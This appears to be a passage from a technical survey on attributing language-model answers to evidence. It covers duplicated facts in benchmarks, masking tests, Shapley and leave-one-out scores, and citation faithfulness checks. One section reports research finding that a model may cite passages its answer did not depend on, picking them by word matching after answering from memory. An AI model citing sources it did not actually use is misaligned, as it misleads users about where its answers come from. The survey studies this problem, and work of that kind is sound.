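Benchmarks don't usually list the copies of a fact, so Yuan and colleagues built a method to find them. It uses Qwen2.5-VL, without any additional training:

1. **Extract the fact.** The model reads the region being tested, along with the question and the answer. It writes the fact as one sentence and lists the key strings (numbers, names or short phrases) exactly as printed.
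2. **Find candidates.** The method collects text blocks from pages that contain a key string or that rank in the top ten for a BM25 search on the fact.
3. **Verify.** The model looks at each candidate and decides whether that block alone states the same fact with the same value.
4. **Mask together.** The method covers the original region and every block that the model accepted.

They compared this with simply masking every block that contains a key string. These are the shares of correct answers that survived each kind of masking:

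| What is masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated location only | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Annotated location and verified copies | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% |
| Annotated location and every block with a key string | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% |
| All annotated instances, as whole blocks | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The bottom row is the target because it uses the copies found by annotation. For Qwen2.5-VL, the verified method lowers survival by 48.3 points, or 78% of the possible 62.1. The share is about the same for the other two models. Masking the annotated location plus the same amount of unrelated text changes survival by less than five points in either direction.

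The method works better for masking than for finding copies across a whole document. Yuan and colleagues aimed to find at least 70% of the pages with copies, with at least half of the accepted pages correct. The method found 47%, with a precision of 50%. A reviewer later judged that ten of the apparent false alarms were real copies, which raised precision to 68% and recall to 55%, still below the 70% target. Masking is easier because only copies in the six-page input matter, and the method found at least one for 21 of Qwen2.5-VL's 29 correct answers.

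Plain string matching removed the answer even more often than the verified method, but it masked about three times the area. A number such as "41%" can appear many times with different meanings, and only 27.5% of the additional blocks masked by string matching were real copies, compared with 60.6% for the verified method. String matching also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the verified method.

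String matching is still useful as a quick first test. If the answer stays the same after every block containing the key string is removed, an evaluator has good reason to check whether it came from a chart, a derivation or prior knowledge. If the answer disappears, the evaluator needs the verified copies to tell whether removing the fact or removing other text caused the change.

### Retrieval and citation scores

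Copies also cause errors when a benchmark compares a system's evidence with a fixed list. In the mudslinging example, a search component that finds page 34 instead of page 7 gets no credit, although both pages give the same number.

Yuan and colleagues rescored four search methods on 46 questions whose evidence had a strict copy on another page. Counting any page in the equivalent set as correct raised the share of questions with a correct top result from 19.6% to 43.5% for BM25, and from 43.5% to 56.5% for ColQwen2, which searches page images. Over all 208 questions, the gain was three to five points. Accepting any page that contains the answer's text is not a good substitute, because for 46% of the questions that text appeared on no evidence page.

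Cho and Lee solve this by including every equivalent passage in the list of correct evidence from the start. With that correction, they found that redundancy may even help a search component by giving it more chances to find a fact. Among the three specialised collections, performance was best on patents, where passages resembled one another least, and worst on federal law, where they resembled one another most. The annual reports fell in between, despite having the most repeated facts. Three collections are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that similar passages with different facts cause more trouble than true copies.

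Copies of the same fact changed the ranking of systems that cite evidence. MMDocRAG scores citations by how well they match the annotated quotes, and in 45.9% of the questions some of those quotes repeat one another. A system that cites only one of the repeated quotes loses credit for the others. Yuan and colleagues changed the scoring so that a system gets credit for an annotated quote it didn't cite if its other citations cover the same facts, and no longer loses credit for citing valid quotes that weren't annotated.

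GPT-4.1 stayed first among the 91 systems under the new scoring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that MMDocRAG's creators had fine-tuned rose from 20th to 4th. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11.4% of pairwise orderings reversed, although about two-fifths of those reversals were between systems that had originally scored within 0.01 of each other. The original scoring favours systems that cite every copy, much as comprehensiveness does.

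### Abstention rules and benchmarks built by masking

Some systems use a deletion test to decide whether to answer. EVICT, which Varun Kotte published in 2026, masks the region a model cites and asks the question again. If the answer hasn't changed, EVICT withholds it, on the assumption that it didn't come from the cited evidence. Kotte lists duplicated evidence as a known failure case.

Yuan and colleagues estimated how often that failure would occur if the model cited the annotated location. EVICT would withhold 86.2% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers to questions with copies, compared with 15.7% for the controls. They also tested the regions the model itself cited, but only 18% of its 99 readable boxes overlapped any instance of the fact, so this test mostly measured how badly the model located its evidence.

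Masking can also distort a benchmark's choice of questions. In *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis (2026) built a set of 296,000 question–answer pairs by masking each element of a page in turn and measuring how much less predictable the answer became for a model. The element with the largest effect was labeled the correct evidence. The process also removes ambiguous cases, including those where the page repeats the information.

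Yuan and colleagues checked which MMLongBench-Doc questions are in this benchmark. It kept 78 of 115 questions without copies (68%) but only 11 of 30 with copies (37%). They didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference. The remaining evidence labels are mostly accurate, since 40 of the 45 they could check covered the annotated region. But a single-region test would look more reliable on this benchmark than it is on ordinary documents, because many of the questions it fails on are missing.

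Methods that estimate each passage's influence from many deletions also have trouble with copies of a fact. Yuan and colleagues found that one such method, ContextCite, splits credit among the copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes similar failures when an input contains near-duplicate passages.

### Leave-one-out necessity in evidence lists

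Listing every copy, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, can make a benchmark look worse on another common measure. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) generate test questions from a company's documents and list supporting quotes for each. To check the lists, they give a strong model only the listed quotes, then remove one at a time. Their necessity score is the share of quotes whose removal makes the answer wrong, among questions the model answers correctly with the full list.

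With the plant, a list that contains only A has a necessity of 1, the best possible score, because removing A leaves nothing. Adding B makes the list more complete but lowers its score to 0, the worst possible, because either copy is enough without the other.

CoverSynth's lists scored between 0.49 and 0.67 on five collections. Sharma and colleagues caution that redundant evidence can lower the score. A passage that helps someone find the answer can also lower it, because the model can answer without that passage once it has the one containing the answer. So a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the quotes are irrelevant.

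This caution is especially important for Sharma and colleagues' legal files, which have near-duplicate content across clients. On these files, CoverSynth scored 0.61 and a competing generator, MiRAGE, scored 0.24. MiRAGE's score may be lower because its lists contain more irrelevant text, or just because they contain more copies of the same facts. The two generators also list evidence in pieces of different sizes, and the researchers warn that removing a whole section is a different test from removing a short quote.

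A simple repair would be to group the quotes by fact and remove each group as a whole. A and B would then form one group, and the list's score would return to 1.

### Why an answer can survive set-level removal

The surviving controls in Yuan and colleagues' experiment show what an evaluator can miss. In each case, text search had found only one location for the fact, yet the model still answered correctly after that location was masked. (These counts exclude questions that the model could answer without the document.)

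| Why the answer survived | InternVL3-8B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the input restated the fact | 3 | 4 |
| The fact was visible in a picture | 3 | 5 |
| The model could count or infer it from the rest | 2 | 3 |
| Human reviewers later found a copy | 0 | 2 |
| The model guessed among a few options | 3 | 0 |
| The model recalled the public source | 0 | 5 |

A better search for copies could fix most of the cases where the input restated the fact or showed it in a picture. It wouldn't help where the reader can infer the fact, because the passages that allow the inference don't state it. For example, an evaluator could delete every mention of a company's total revenue but leave a table of revenue by division, which the reader can add up. To find such evidence, the evaluator can delete the copies and then search the remaining text for sufficient sets. In the plant example,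 this search would find {C, D}, which together allow the reader to infer the fact.

GPT-6.1 Sol gave the five recalled answers when it had the masked pages, but it had failed the same questions without the document. The surrounding text probably helped it recognise the source. A reader that fails on an empty input may therefore still be answering from training when it has the documents.

If deleting every copy of a fact makes the reader lose the answer, the cause may be the loss of other information in the deleted blocks. Masking random text of the same size doesn't rule this out, since random text is less likely to be relevant. A better check is to restore one block at a time while the others stay deleted. If restoring either of two blocks on its own brings the answer back, the fact they share is the most likely reason.

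## Dividing credit among passages that say the same thing

Set-level removal gives a single result for all the copies of a fact. Many tools give each passage its own score, so that a system can rank sources, shorten an input or pay the publishers whose pages it used. When several passages say the same thing, their scores depend largely on how the method divides credit among the passages.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

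The leave-one-out score takes the least computation. In the yes/no version of the plant example, an input is worth 1 if it yields "1974" and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any one passage still yields "1974", so every leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0, both for the passages that state the year and for the description of the town.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members, also takes smaller inputs into account. Start with an empty input and add the passages one at a time. A passage's contribution is the change in value when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

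φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(passages before i, plus i) − v(passages before i)]

Here v is the value of an input. The town description E never changes the answer, so its score is 0 and we can ignore it. That leaves 24 orders of A, B, C and D, and in each of them exactly one passage raises the value from 0 to 1:

- **A** does so in ten orders: the six where it comes first, and the four where it comes second, after C or D. Its score is 10/24 = 5/12.
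- **B** also scores 5/12, by the same count.
- **C** does so only in the two orders that start with D and then C, so it scores 2/24 = 1/12.
- **D** also scores 1/12.

These scores add up to 1, the full value of the input. With the reader's actual probabilities, they add up to 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, and A's score is roughly 0.36, compared with a leave-one-out score of 0.01. The reader that had learned the plant's history in training gave "1974" a probability of 0.95 on an empty input, so its passages' scores add up to only 0.01.

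As Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set out, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The scores add up to the value of the whole input.
- Passages that make the same contribution to every possible input get the same score.
- A passage that never changes anything gets 0.
- If the value is a sum of two separate measures, each passage's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

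Leave-one-out fails the condition that scores add up to the total.

### How extra copies dilute the scores

Suppose an answer depends on one fact, and n passages state it identically. Whatever order the passages are added in, the first copy gets all the credit, so each copy's Shapley value is 1/n. A passage that scores 1 as the only source drops to 1/10 when nine copies are added, although its text supports the answer just as well as before.

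ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead divides credit using a linear model. It repeatedly removes random parts of the input and measures how probable the reader's original answer is given what remains. It then fits the linear model to predict this result from which parts were present. Each part's score is its coefficient, and the fitting method, Lasso, pushes small coefficients to zero.

For yes/no outcomes, if each passage stays with probability one half and we ignore the Lasso step, a passage's coefficient is the answer's survival rate with the passage minus its survival rate without it. That gives 0.375 for A and B, 0.125 for C and D, and 0 for E. When n copies state the only relevant fact, a copy makes a difference only if the random removal has deleted all the others, so its coefficient is (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹:

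| Copies of the only relevant fact | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Linear fit, each | Linear fit, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The copies' Shapley values always add up to 1 here, but the linear fit gives a heavily repeated fact almost no credit, even in total. Actual ContextCite scores are based on probabilities rather than yes/no outcomes, so they won't match these figures exactly. KernelSHAP, an older and more general method, also fits a linear model, but it weights the random inputs so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

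### ContextCite with real copies

Yuan and colleagues tested ContextCite on the six-page inputs from their masking experiment, using the small text-only model. They split the pages into text blocks and ran 128 random removals for each question, keeping each block with probability one half. They compared 24 correctly answered questions with a copy in the input to 44 controls without one.

| | With a copy | Controls |
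|---|---|---|
| Mean best rank of the annotated block | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean score of the annotated block | 10.1 | 32.8 |
| Score of all instances together | 30.6 | not applicable |

The annotated block scored about a third as much as a control's single block, but all instances of the fact together scored nearly as much as that single block. Someone who read only the top few blocks would often miss the annotated evidence, although ContextCite had detected that the fact mattered.

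The scores are better evidence of this than the ranks. The 95% intervals for the ranks overlap (3.0 to 29.4 with a copy, 1.3 to 5.2 without), so a few very badly ranked blocks may account for much of the gap. The intervals for the scores are far apart (6.2 to 14.3 with a copy, 25.3 to 41.4 without). However, Yuan and colleagues didn't adjust the scores for answer length, and the results for individual blocks were unstable. Block scores from 64 and 128 removals had a rank correlation of only 0.46, so the averages are more trustworthy than the ranking for any one question.

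### Telling copies from partners

A's score of 5/12 doesn't reveal that B is a copy of it, and C's 1/12 doesn't reveal that C needs D. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, describe a quantity that can, called the Harsanyi dividend, which is the value a group creates beyond what its smaller subgroups create. For a pair of passages, it is

dividend(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing)

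In the yes/no example, the dividend of A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and that of C and D is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A negative dividend means the passages can replace each other, and a positive one means they work together. If we use the reader's probabilities and again assume that A and B together give 0.95, the dividends are −0.82 and +0.70. Computing each dividend takes only four runs of the reader, or fewer if some results are already available.

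Splitting every group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley values. A gets 1 for its own dividend, loses 1/2 for its overlap with B and 1/3 for its overlap with the pair C and D, and gains 1/4 from the group of all four, for a total of 5/12. A's score therefore combines what it can do alone with how easily other passages can replace it.

Chen and colleagues suggest using dividends to find sentences that link other evidence, but they haven't built or tested such a method. They also sketch a theory that arranges a text into a hierarchy and assumes that a sentence never becomes less valuable as more text is added. Copies violate that assumption, since B is worth 1 alone but adds nothing once A is present.

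### Scoring duplicated sentences

*Shapley Context Pruning* uses Shapley values to shorten inputs. To avoid running a large reader thousands of times, it trains a network with about 3 million parameters to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question. Training pushes the Shapley values of sentences that people marked as supporting evidence above those of other sentences. The system then estimates each sentence's Shapley value from 50 random orderings of the sentences and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

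To show what happens when sentences repeat the same information, Chen and colleagues wrote a question about a painkiller's current standard dose and who issued it. Two sentences give the dose, two name the issuer, and a fifth cancels the old dose.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Old manual: the dose is 5 mg | −1 | −0.8 |
| New dose is 8 mg (two sentences) | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
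| Issuer is Gu Ning (two sentences) | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Four irrelevant notices | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out can't distinguish the duplicated evidence from a notice about hallway lights, but the Shapley scores separate them clearly. This is one example, built to make leave-one-out fail, and the scores describe the small network rather than a reader.

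High scores for copies aren't always useful. In the same example, keeping the three sentences with the highest Shapley values would keep the cancellation and both statements of the dose, but neither sentence that names the issuer. The shortened text would answer only half the question. A system with a tight length limit should choose one sentence, then recalculate the value of the others given that choice.

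Shapley scores and leave-one-out performed almost identically on ordinary benchmarks. With the same network, Shapley scores ranked a supporting sentence above an irrelevant one in 78.4% of pairs on HotpotQA, and leave-one-out did so in 77.9%. On MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions, both figures were 77.3%. Leave-one-out was also faster, taking 0.8 seconds on HotpotQA against 1.9 for Shapley scores. When the researchers hid five relevant sentences in a long text, Shapley scores from 50 orders had lower mean recall than leave-one-out (0.655 against 0.685) and needed about 500 orders to match it.

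These results don't show that redundancy is harmless. HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, where Cho and Lee found that only 1.4% of facts appeared in another passage, so the benchmark probably contains few repeated facts. A company's financial reports would be a harder test for leave-one-out.

### Sharing credit among publishers

Patel and colleagues want to divide credit among the websites behind an AI search answer, so that the search company can pay them. Their method, MaxShapley, asks a language model to split the answer into key points and to score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then

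v(S) = sum over key points of [weight × highest support score in S]

Because only the best source counts for each point, a simple calculation gives the exact Shapley values. Suppose that for the key point "the plant opened in 1974", the judge gives A and B a score of 1 each, C and D 0.2 each, and E 0. A, B, C and D all score at least 0.2, so they split that 0.2 equally and get 0.05 each. Only A and B score higher, so they split the remaining 0.8 and get another 0.4 each. The Shapley values are therefore 0.45 each for A and B, 0.05 each for C and D, and 0 for E.

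Copies therefore share the credit for a key point equally, and adding another copy with the same support score doesn't change the total for that point. But the method undervalues chains. If C and D were the only passages, the input's value would be 0.2, the same as for either one alone, even though together they establish the year.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that two annotators had labelled as relevant or irrelevant. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, MaxShapley's top sources overlapped closely with the relevant ones (0.88 out of 1). It used 5.4% of the tokens needed for exact Shapley values, and KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar accuracy. KernelSHAP is a strong comparison because, according to Patel and colleagues, Nematov and colleagues (2025) found it more accurate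 and efficient than other Shapley-based methods for attributing answers to sources.

The test measures agreement with relevance labels over all the questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of copies. Its standard for exact Shapley values is also imperfect, because computing them required a language-model judge to grade a newly written answer for each set of sources. In one case, two answers that meant the same thing received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. With grades that inconsistent, two identical sources could get quite different scores just because removing one changed the wording of the answer.

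Equal sharing also rewards publishers for duplicating their pages. If two publishers each have one page stating the only relevant fact, each gets half the credit. If one of them posts a second copy at another address, its share rises to two thirds. A payment system would need to merge each publisher's duplicates before calculating the scores.

For every method except MaxShapley, Patel and colleagues set scores below 0.05 to zero to remove noise. This does little harm with six sources, but if 25 passages repeated the only relevant fact, each would score 0.04 and the cut-off would set them all to zero.

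### Taking the minimum instead of the average

A passage can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing when all the others are present. Shapley values are therefore useful for assigning credit but not for deciding which passages to discard. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average contribution with the smallest one, so a feature scores above 0 only if it helps in every order in which features can be added.

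In one example, three measurements are taken in a row. The second is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus more noise, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. The Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so all three measurements seem to matter. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly show that only the last measurement is needed when all three are available.

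In the plant example, every passage has a minimum of 0, because neither A nor B adds anything after the other. Leave-one-out also gives every passage a score of 0. Zheng and Raskutti prove that a feature's minimum is 0 exactly when its leave-one-out score is 0, provided that a feature that adds nothing to a smaller set also adds nothing to a larger one.

Chains violate that condition. If the input is only C and D, C contributes nothing when it comes first but completes the subtraction when it comes after D. C and D each have a minimum contribution of 0, even though deleting either one loses the answer. Applied to passages, the method could therefore label essential evidence as redundant, which is a more serious mistake than failing to choose between two copies.

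In simulations with 20 numerical features, MinShap chose more consistent sets of features than a standard leave-one-out method. The average overlap between the sets chosen in different simulations was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out. Repeating leave-one-out on many subsamples removed most of MinShap's advantage but took much longer. Some features were strongly correlated, but none were exact copies, and the tests didn't involve text or language models.

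### Computing costs

The number of runs matters most when each one requires a large reader:

| Method | 5 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 reader runs | 21 reader runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 32 reader runs | 1,048,576 reader runs |
| Shapley values or minimums from 50 random orders | at most 32 different inputs | up to 952 reader runs |
| ContextCite with 128 removals | at most 32 different inputs | 129 reader runs |
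| MaxShapley, one key point | 5 support scores from a judge | 20 support scores from a judge |

ContextCite's count includes the run on the full input, and MaxShapley also needs a call to split the answer into key points. Chen and colleagues' small network takes much less compute to run than any reader. With 50 orders, it scored the sentences for 612 questions in 2.5 seconds, not counting the time to convert the text into numbers.

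Sampling orders adds noise. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is within

B × √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε

of the true Shapley value. Here n is the number of passages, M is the number of orders, B is the largest possible value of an input, and ε is the error in the network's estimates. If the evaluator runs the reader directly, ε is 0. For the five plant passages at 95% confidence, 50 orders guarantee an error of at most 0.46, which is larger than A's entire score. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 4,200 orders.

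Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. With 50 orders, the standard deviation of A's estimated score is about 0.07. Because A and B share the credit, the gap between their estimated scores has a standard deviation of 0.13, even though their true scores are equal. An evaluator who knows that they are copies can average the two estimates instead of treating the gap as evidence that the reader relied more on one.

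### What equal credit means

Suppose one reader takes the year from A whenever A is in the input, and another takes it from B whenever B is there. Each uses the remaining evidence if its preferred passage is missing. Both answer "1974" on exactly the same inputs, so every method that removes passages and checks the answer gives them the same scores.

The equal scores of 5/12 follow from the condition that interchangeable passages must get equal credit, so they don't show that a reader used both passages or took half of its answer from each. MaxShapley provides even less evidence of what the reader used, since it scores support without running the reader again. Telling the two readers apart requires evidence other than whether the answer stays the same after a deletion.

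Splitting credit equally makes sense when dividing a payment between two publishers who supplied the same fact. To measure how much an answer depends on a fact, it is better to add up the credit of all its copies. If the answer depends on only one fact, the copies' Shapley values add up to 1, however many copies there are.

The sum is less reliable when other facts also contribute. The last column below shows a more stable alternative, which adds or removes all the copies of a fact together, as if they were one passage:

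| Passages in the input | Fact | Sum of its copies' Shapley values | Shapley value of the copies as one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | Opening year | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C, D | Opening year | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| A, B, a third copy, C, D | Opening year | 9/10 | 2/3 |
| C, D | Running time | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C, D, G | Running time | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Extra copies of the opening year reduce the credit for the subtraction, because one of them is more likely to arrive before both C and D. Extra copies of the running time increase it. In the last row, G repeats the running time in D, so the running time usually arrives before C, and the closing date in C then completes the answer. C therefore gets two thirds of the credit. Combining the copies before calculating the scores avoids both distortions.

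Combining passages that state the same fact before dividing credit also reduces computation. If 20 passages contain only five different facts, exact Shapley values take 32 runs of the reader instead of more than a million. The evaluator has to identify the copies beforehand, though, and any copy they miss will still receive a share of the credit.

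## Checking whether the model used the selected passage

Deletion can't tell a reader that took the year from A from one that took it from B, so the sufficiency test can pass a passage the reader never used. This can happen for four reasons, and each needs its own check:

| Why an unused passage passes | Check |
|---|---|
| The reader already knew the answer | Run the reader with no passages |
| Other text in the selection supports the answer | Remove one passage at a time from the selection |
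| The shortened input is unlike the reader's training data | Compare with random selections of equal length |
| The reader took the fact from another copy | Change the fact in one copy only |

### Answers the reader already knew

The empty-context run takes only one run per question. It exposes a reader that would pass any selection because it already knows the answer.

But Abbas and colleagues found that a model that can answer a question from training may still take the answer from the passages. They used 800 questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and replaced only numbers, such as years, that appeared in both the answer and the passages with false ones. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from training. They discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the answer contained neither the original number nor the false one.

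Qwen2.5-7B gave the right number without any passages for 220 of its claims. After the edit, it followed the false passages on 191 of these and gave the original number on the other 29. An evaluator who took a correct answer without passages as proof that the model's answer came from training would have been wrong about 87% of the 220 claims. The model also gave the original number for six of the 205 claims it couldn't answer without passages, perhaps because the surrounding text helped it recall the number.

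A low probability on the empty input is therefore good evidence that the passages mattered, but a high one leaves the question open.

In their first version of this experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. After they edited the titles too and dropped questions that contained the original number, the share of answers that seemed to come from training fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

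Qwen2.5-7B also kept the original date more often when the edit was larger. It did so for 4.6% of claims when dates were moved by two to five years, and for 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. The method therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible date, which is often the right response.

### Passage tests against a test at one word

Abbas and colleagues used these labels to compare ten methods for finding where an answer came from. They measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen claim from training as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. These are averages over the six models:

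| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number when the passages are added | 0.79 |
| Change over the whole sentence when the passages are added | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 to 0.62 |
| Necessity | 0.59 |
| A separate model's check that the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

The best method is to run the model on its own answer with and without the passages, and compare its predictions at the position where the number appears. If the model already gives a high probability to "1974" without the passages, adding them changes the prediction little, which suggests that the answer came from training.

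Passage-level tests do worse partly because copies of the passage and the model's memory keep the drop after deletion small, whatever the real source was. Deletion also removes support for every possible number at once, so it never tests the passage's number against the number in the model's memory.

They also lose information by averaging over a sentence of about a dozen tokens when only one carries the disputed number. Comparing whole sentences with and without all the passages scores 0.67 to 0.70, hardly better than sufficiency. Most of the gap up to 0.79 therefore seems to come from looking only at the disputed number, and a deletion test that did the same might narrow it.

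The 0.79 also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the experiment gave it the position of the disputed number. When Abbas and colleagues had the method check every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. That is still higher than the scores on the same model for sufficiency (0.596) and for the better-known form of leave-one-out (0.541), which uses the largest drop from removing any one passage.

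More fundamentally, the method detects what the model had learned in training rather than what it used to answer. Among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without passages, the method scored only 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it isn't accurate enough to act on. If failing to flag a claim that came from training is as bad as wrongly flagging a sound one, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are right, and no more than 45% were right for any model.

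None of these scores indicates which copy a model read. The experiment changed every passage that contained the number, so it can show whether the model got the number from the passages or from training, but not whether it used passage A or passage B.

### Correct citations that the answer didn't depend on

A support check scores close to chance because a model that answers from memory can still cite a passage that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models find such passages by matching words, and tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources.

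They took short phrases that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each to the end of another passage, without any facts to support it. They then asked the question again. In 63% to 70% of cases, the model made the same statement as before. Among those cases, it cited the altered passage this often:

| Passage that received the phrase | Cited for the statement |
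|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues' test can't establish their claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised. The model may have cited both the altered passage and the original source, so the original citation could still be faithful. The 57% figure also comes from passages altered to attract a citation. The test assumes that the added phrase doesn't change how the model finds its answer, and they say that confirming this would require examining the model's internal states.

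The result does show that a citation can depend on a few matching words. If a model picks its citations this way, it might take an answer from A but cite B just because B repeats the answer's words.

### Padding in the selection

A selection of A and E passes the sufficiency test easily, although E only describes the town. An evaluator can find unneeded passages by keeping only the selection in the input and removing one passage at a time. Removing E leaves the probability at 0.94, while removing A lowers it to 0.10.

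If the selection consists of two passages, A and B, that contain the same evidence, each looks like padding while the other remains, so the evaluator has to retest after each removal. This procedure removes the padding, but the remaining passage may be the copy that the model ignored.

A selection can also pass just because it is long. Any three of the five plant passages keep the answer's probability at 0.90 or higher, assuming again that adding a passage never lowers it. Nine of the ten possible trios include A or B, and the tenth is C, D and E. A selector that picked three passages at random would therefore always pass, so its good sufficiency score would not show that it selects well.

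### Shortened inputs and random selections

The reader may have been trained on few inputs as short or disjointed as a selection. If the reader's probability changes on such an input, the evaluator needs to know whether the evidence or the input's unusual form caused the change.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked all but 5% of the pixels in small photographs from ten classes. They chose which pixels to keep with the same kind of backward search that finds sufficient passages. One network classified 92.5% of the masked images correctly, the same as with the full photographs, and was slightly more confident on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images got 19.2% right.

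With a random 5% of the pixels, the network got 10.0% of the images right, no better than guessing. So it wasn't simply confident about any masked image, and the chosen pixels carried information it could use, even though they looked meaningless to people. Carter and colleagues warn that an explanation method designed to look sensible could hide the network's use of such pixels.

They argue that these are real patterns in the data, because new networks trained on only the selected pixels became nearly as accurate as networks trained on full images. But an earlier network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, so the choice itself could have revealed the class, like the private code that worried Yu and colleagues. The experiment also can't show whether the earlier network relied on those pixels when it had the full image.

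Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the comparison with random selections into a general test for language models. They measure how much of the prediction remains when the model sees only the selected words, after subtracting what it predicts on an empty input. They repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the chosen one beats.

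In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, and the selection is "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50, so the selection keeps (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal. If it beats 46 of the 50 random selections, its win rate is 92%.

They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using two ways of ranking words by importance. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the selected words did worse than random words, with a win rate below 50%.

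Basu and Chakraborty also replaced the unselected words with words from other examples instead of deleting them. This keeps the text at its usual length, but it can change the verdict. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods, because a selection that wins under both is less likely to have scored well because of the unusual input that one method creates.

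### Comprehensiveness can also give too much credit

Removing a lot of text can lower the answer's probability even if that text contains no evidence. Basu and Chakraborty compared their verdicts with ERASER's on 120 combinations of ten large models, six tasks and two scores. The selections were steps in the models' written reasoning rather than passages from documents.

They counted ERASER's result as positive if its score was at least 0.5, and their own as positive if the win rate was at least 55%. They report that the two results for comprehensiveness differed in 53 configurations (44%), and that only ERASER's was positive in 49 of those. For example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a film-review task but a win rate of 20%, meaning that removing random steps usually did at least as much damage as removing the selected ones.

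This is good evidence that a high comprehensiveness score should be compared with a random baseline. But the 44% figure probably covers both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because the 120 configurations and the published examples of disagreement include sufficiency scores. The figure also depends on the 0.5 cut-off, which Basu and Chakraborty chose. ERASER includes random orderings as a baseline, and an evaluator who used that baseline would avoid some of these mistakes.

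When evidence is redundant, random selections are hard to beat. If the plant selection is C and D, seven of the other nine pairs include A or B and do better. The selection beats only the two pairs that combine C or D with the town description, a win rate of 22%. Under Basu and Chakraborty's labels, it would be "anti-faithful" even if the reader did get the year by subtraction. An evaluator could avoid this by drawing the random passages from text that doesn't support the answer.

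Another option is to train the reader on inputs with parts missing, so that short inputs are less unusual. Carter and colleagues trained networks on images with 20% of the pixels randomly removed, which lowered one network's accuracy from 92.5% to 91.0% and made its sufficient subsets larger. But this training changes the model. Basu and Chakraborty object to a similar method because an evaluator usually wants to know about the model already in use.

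### Changing the fact in one copy

To find out whether the reader took the year from A or B, an evaluator can change the year in A to 1976 and leave it as 1974 in B. Unlike deletion, this makes the two passages support different answers.

The result depends on how the reader gets the year. The last column changes the closing date in C from 1999 to 2001, so that subtracting 25 years gives 1976:

| Where the reader gets the year | A changed | B changed | A and B changed | C changed |
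|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1976 | 1974 | 1976 | 1974 |
| B | 1974 | 1976 | 1976 | 1974 |
| C and D, by subtraction | 1974 | 1974 | 1974 | 1976 |
| Training | 1974 | 1974 | 1974 | 1974 |
| The year with the most support | 1974 | 1974 | 1976 | 1974 |

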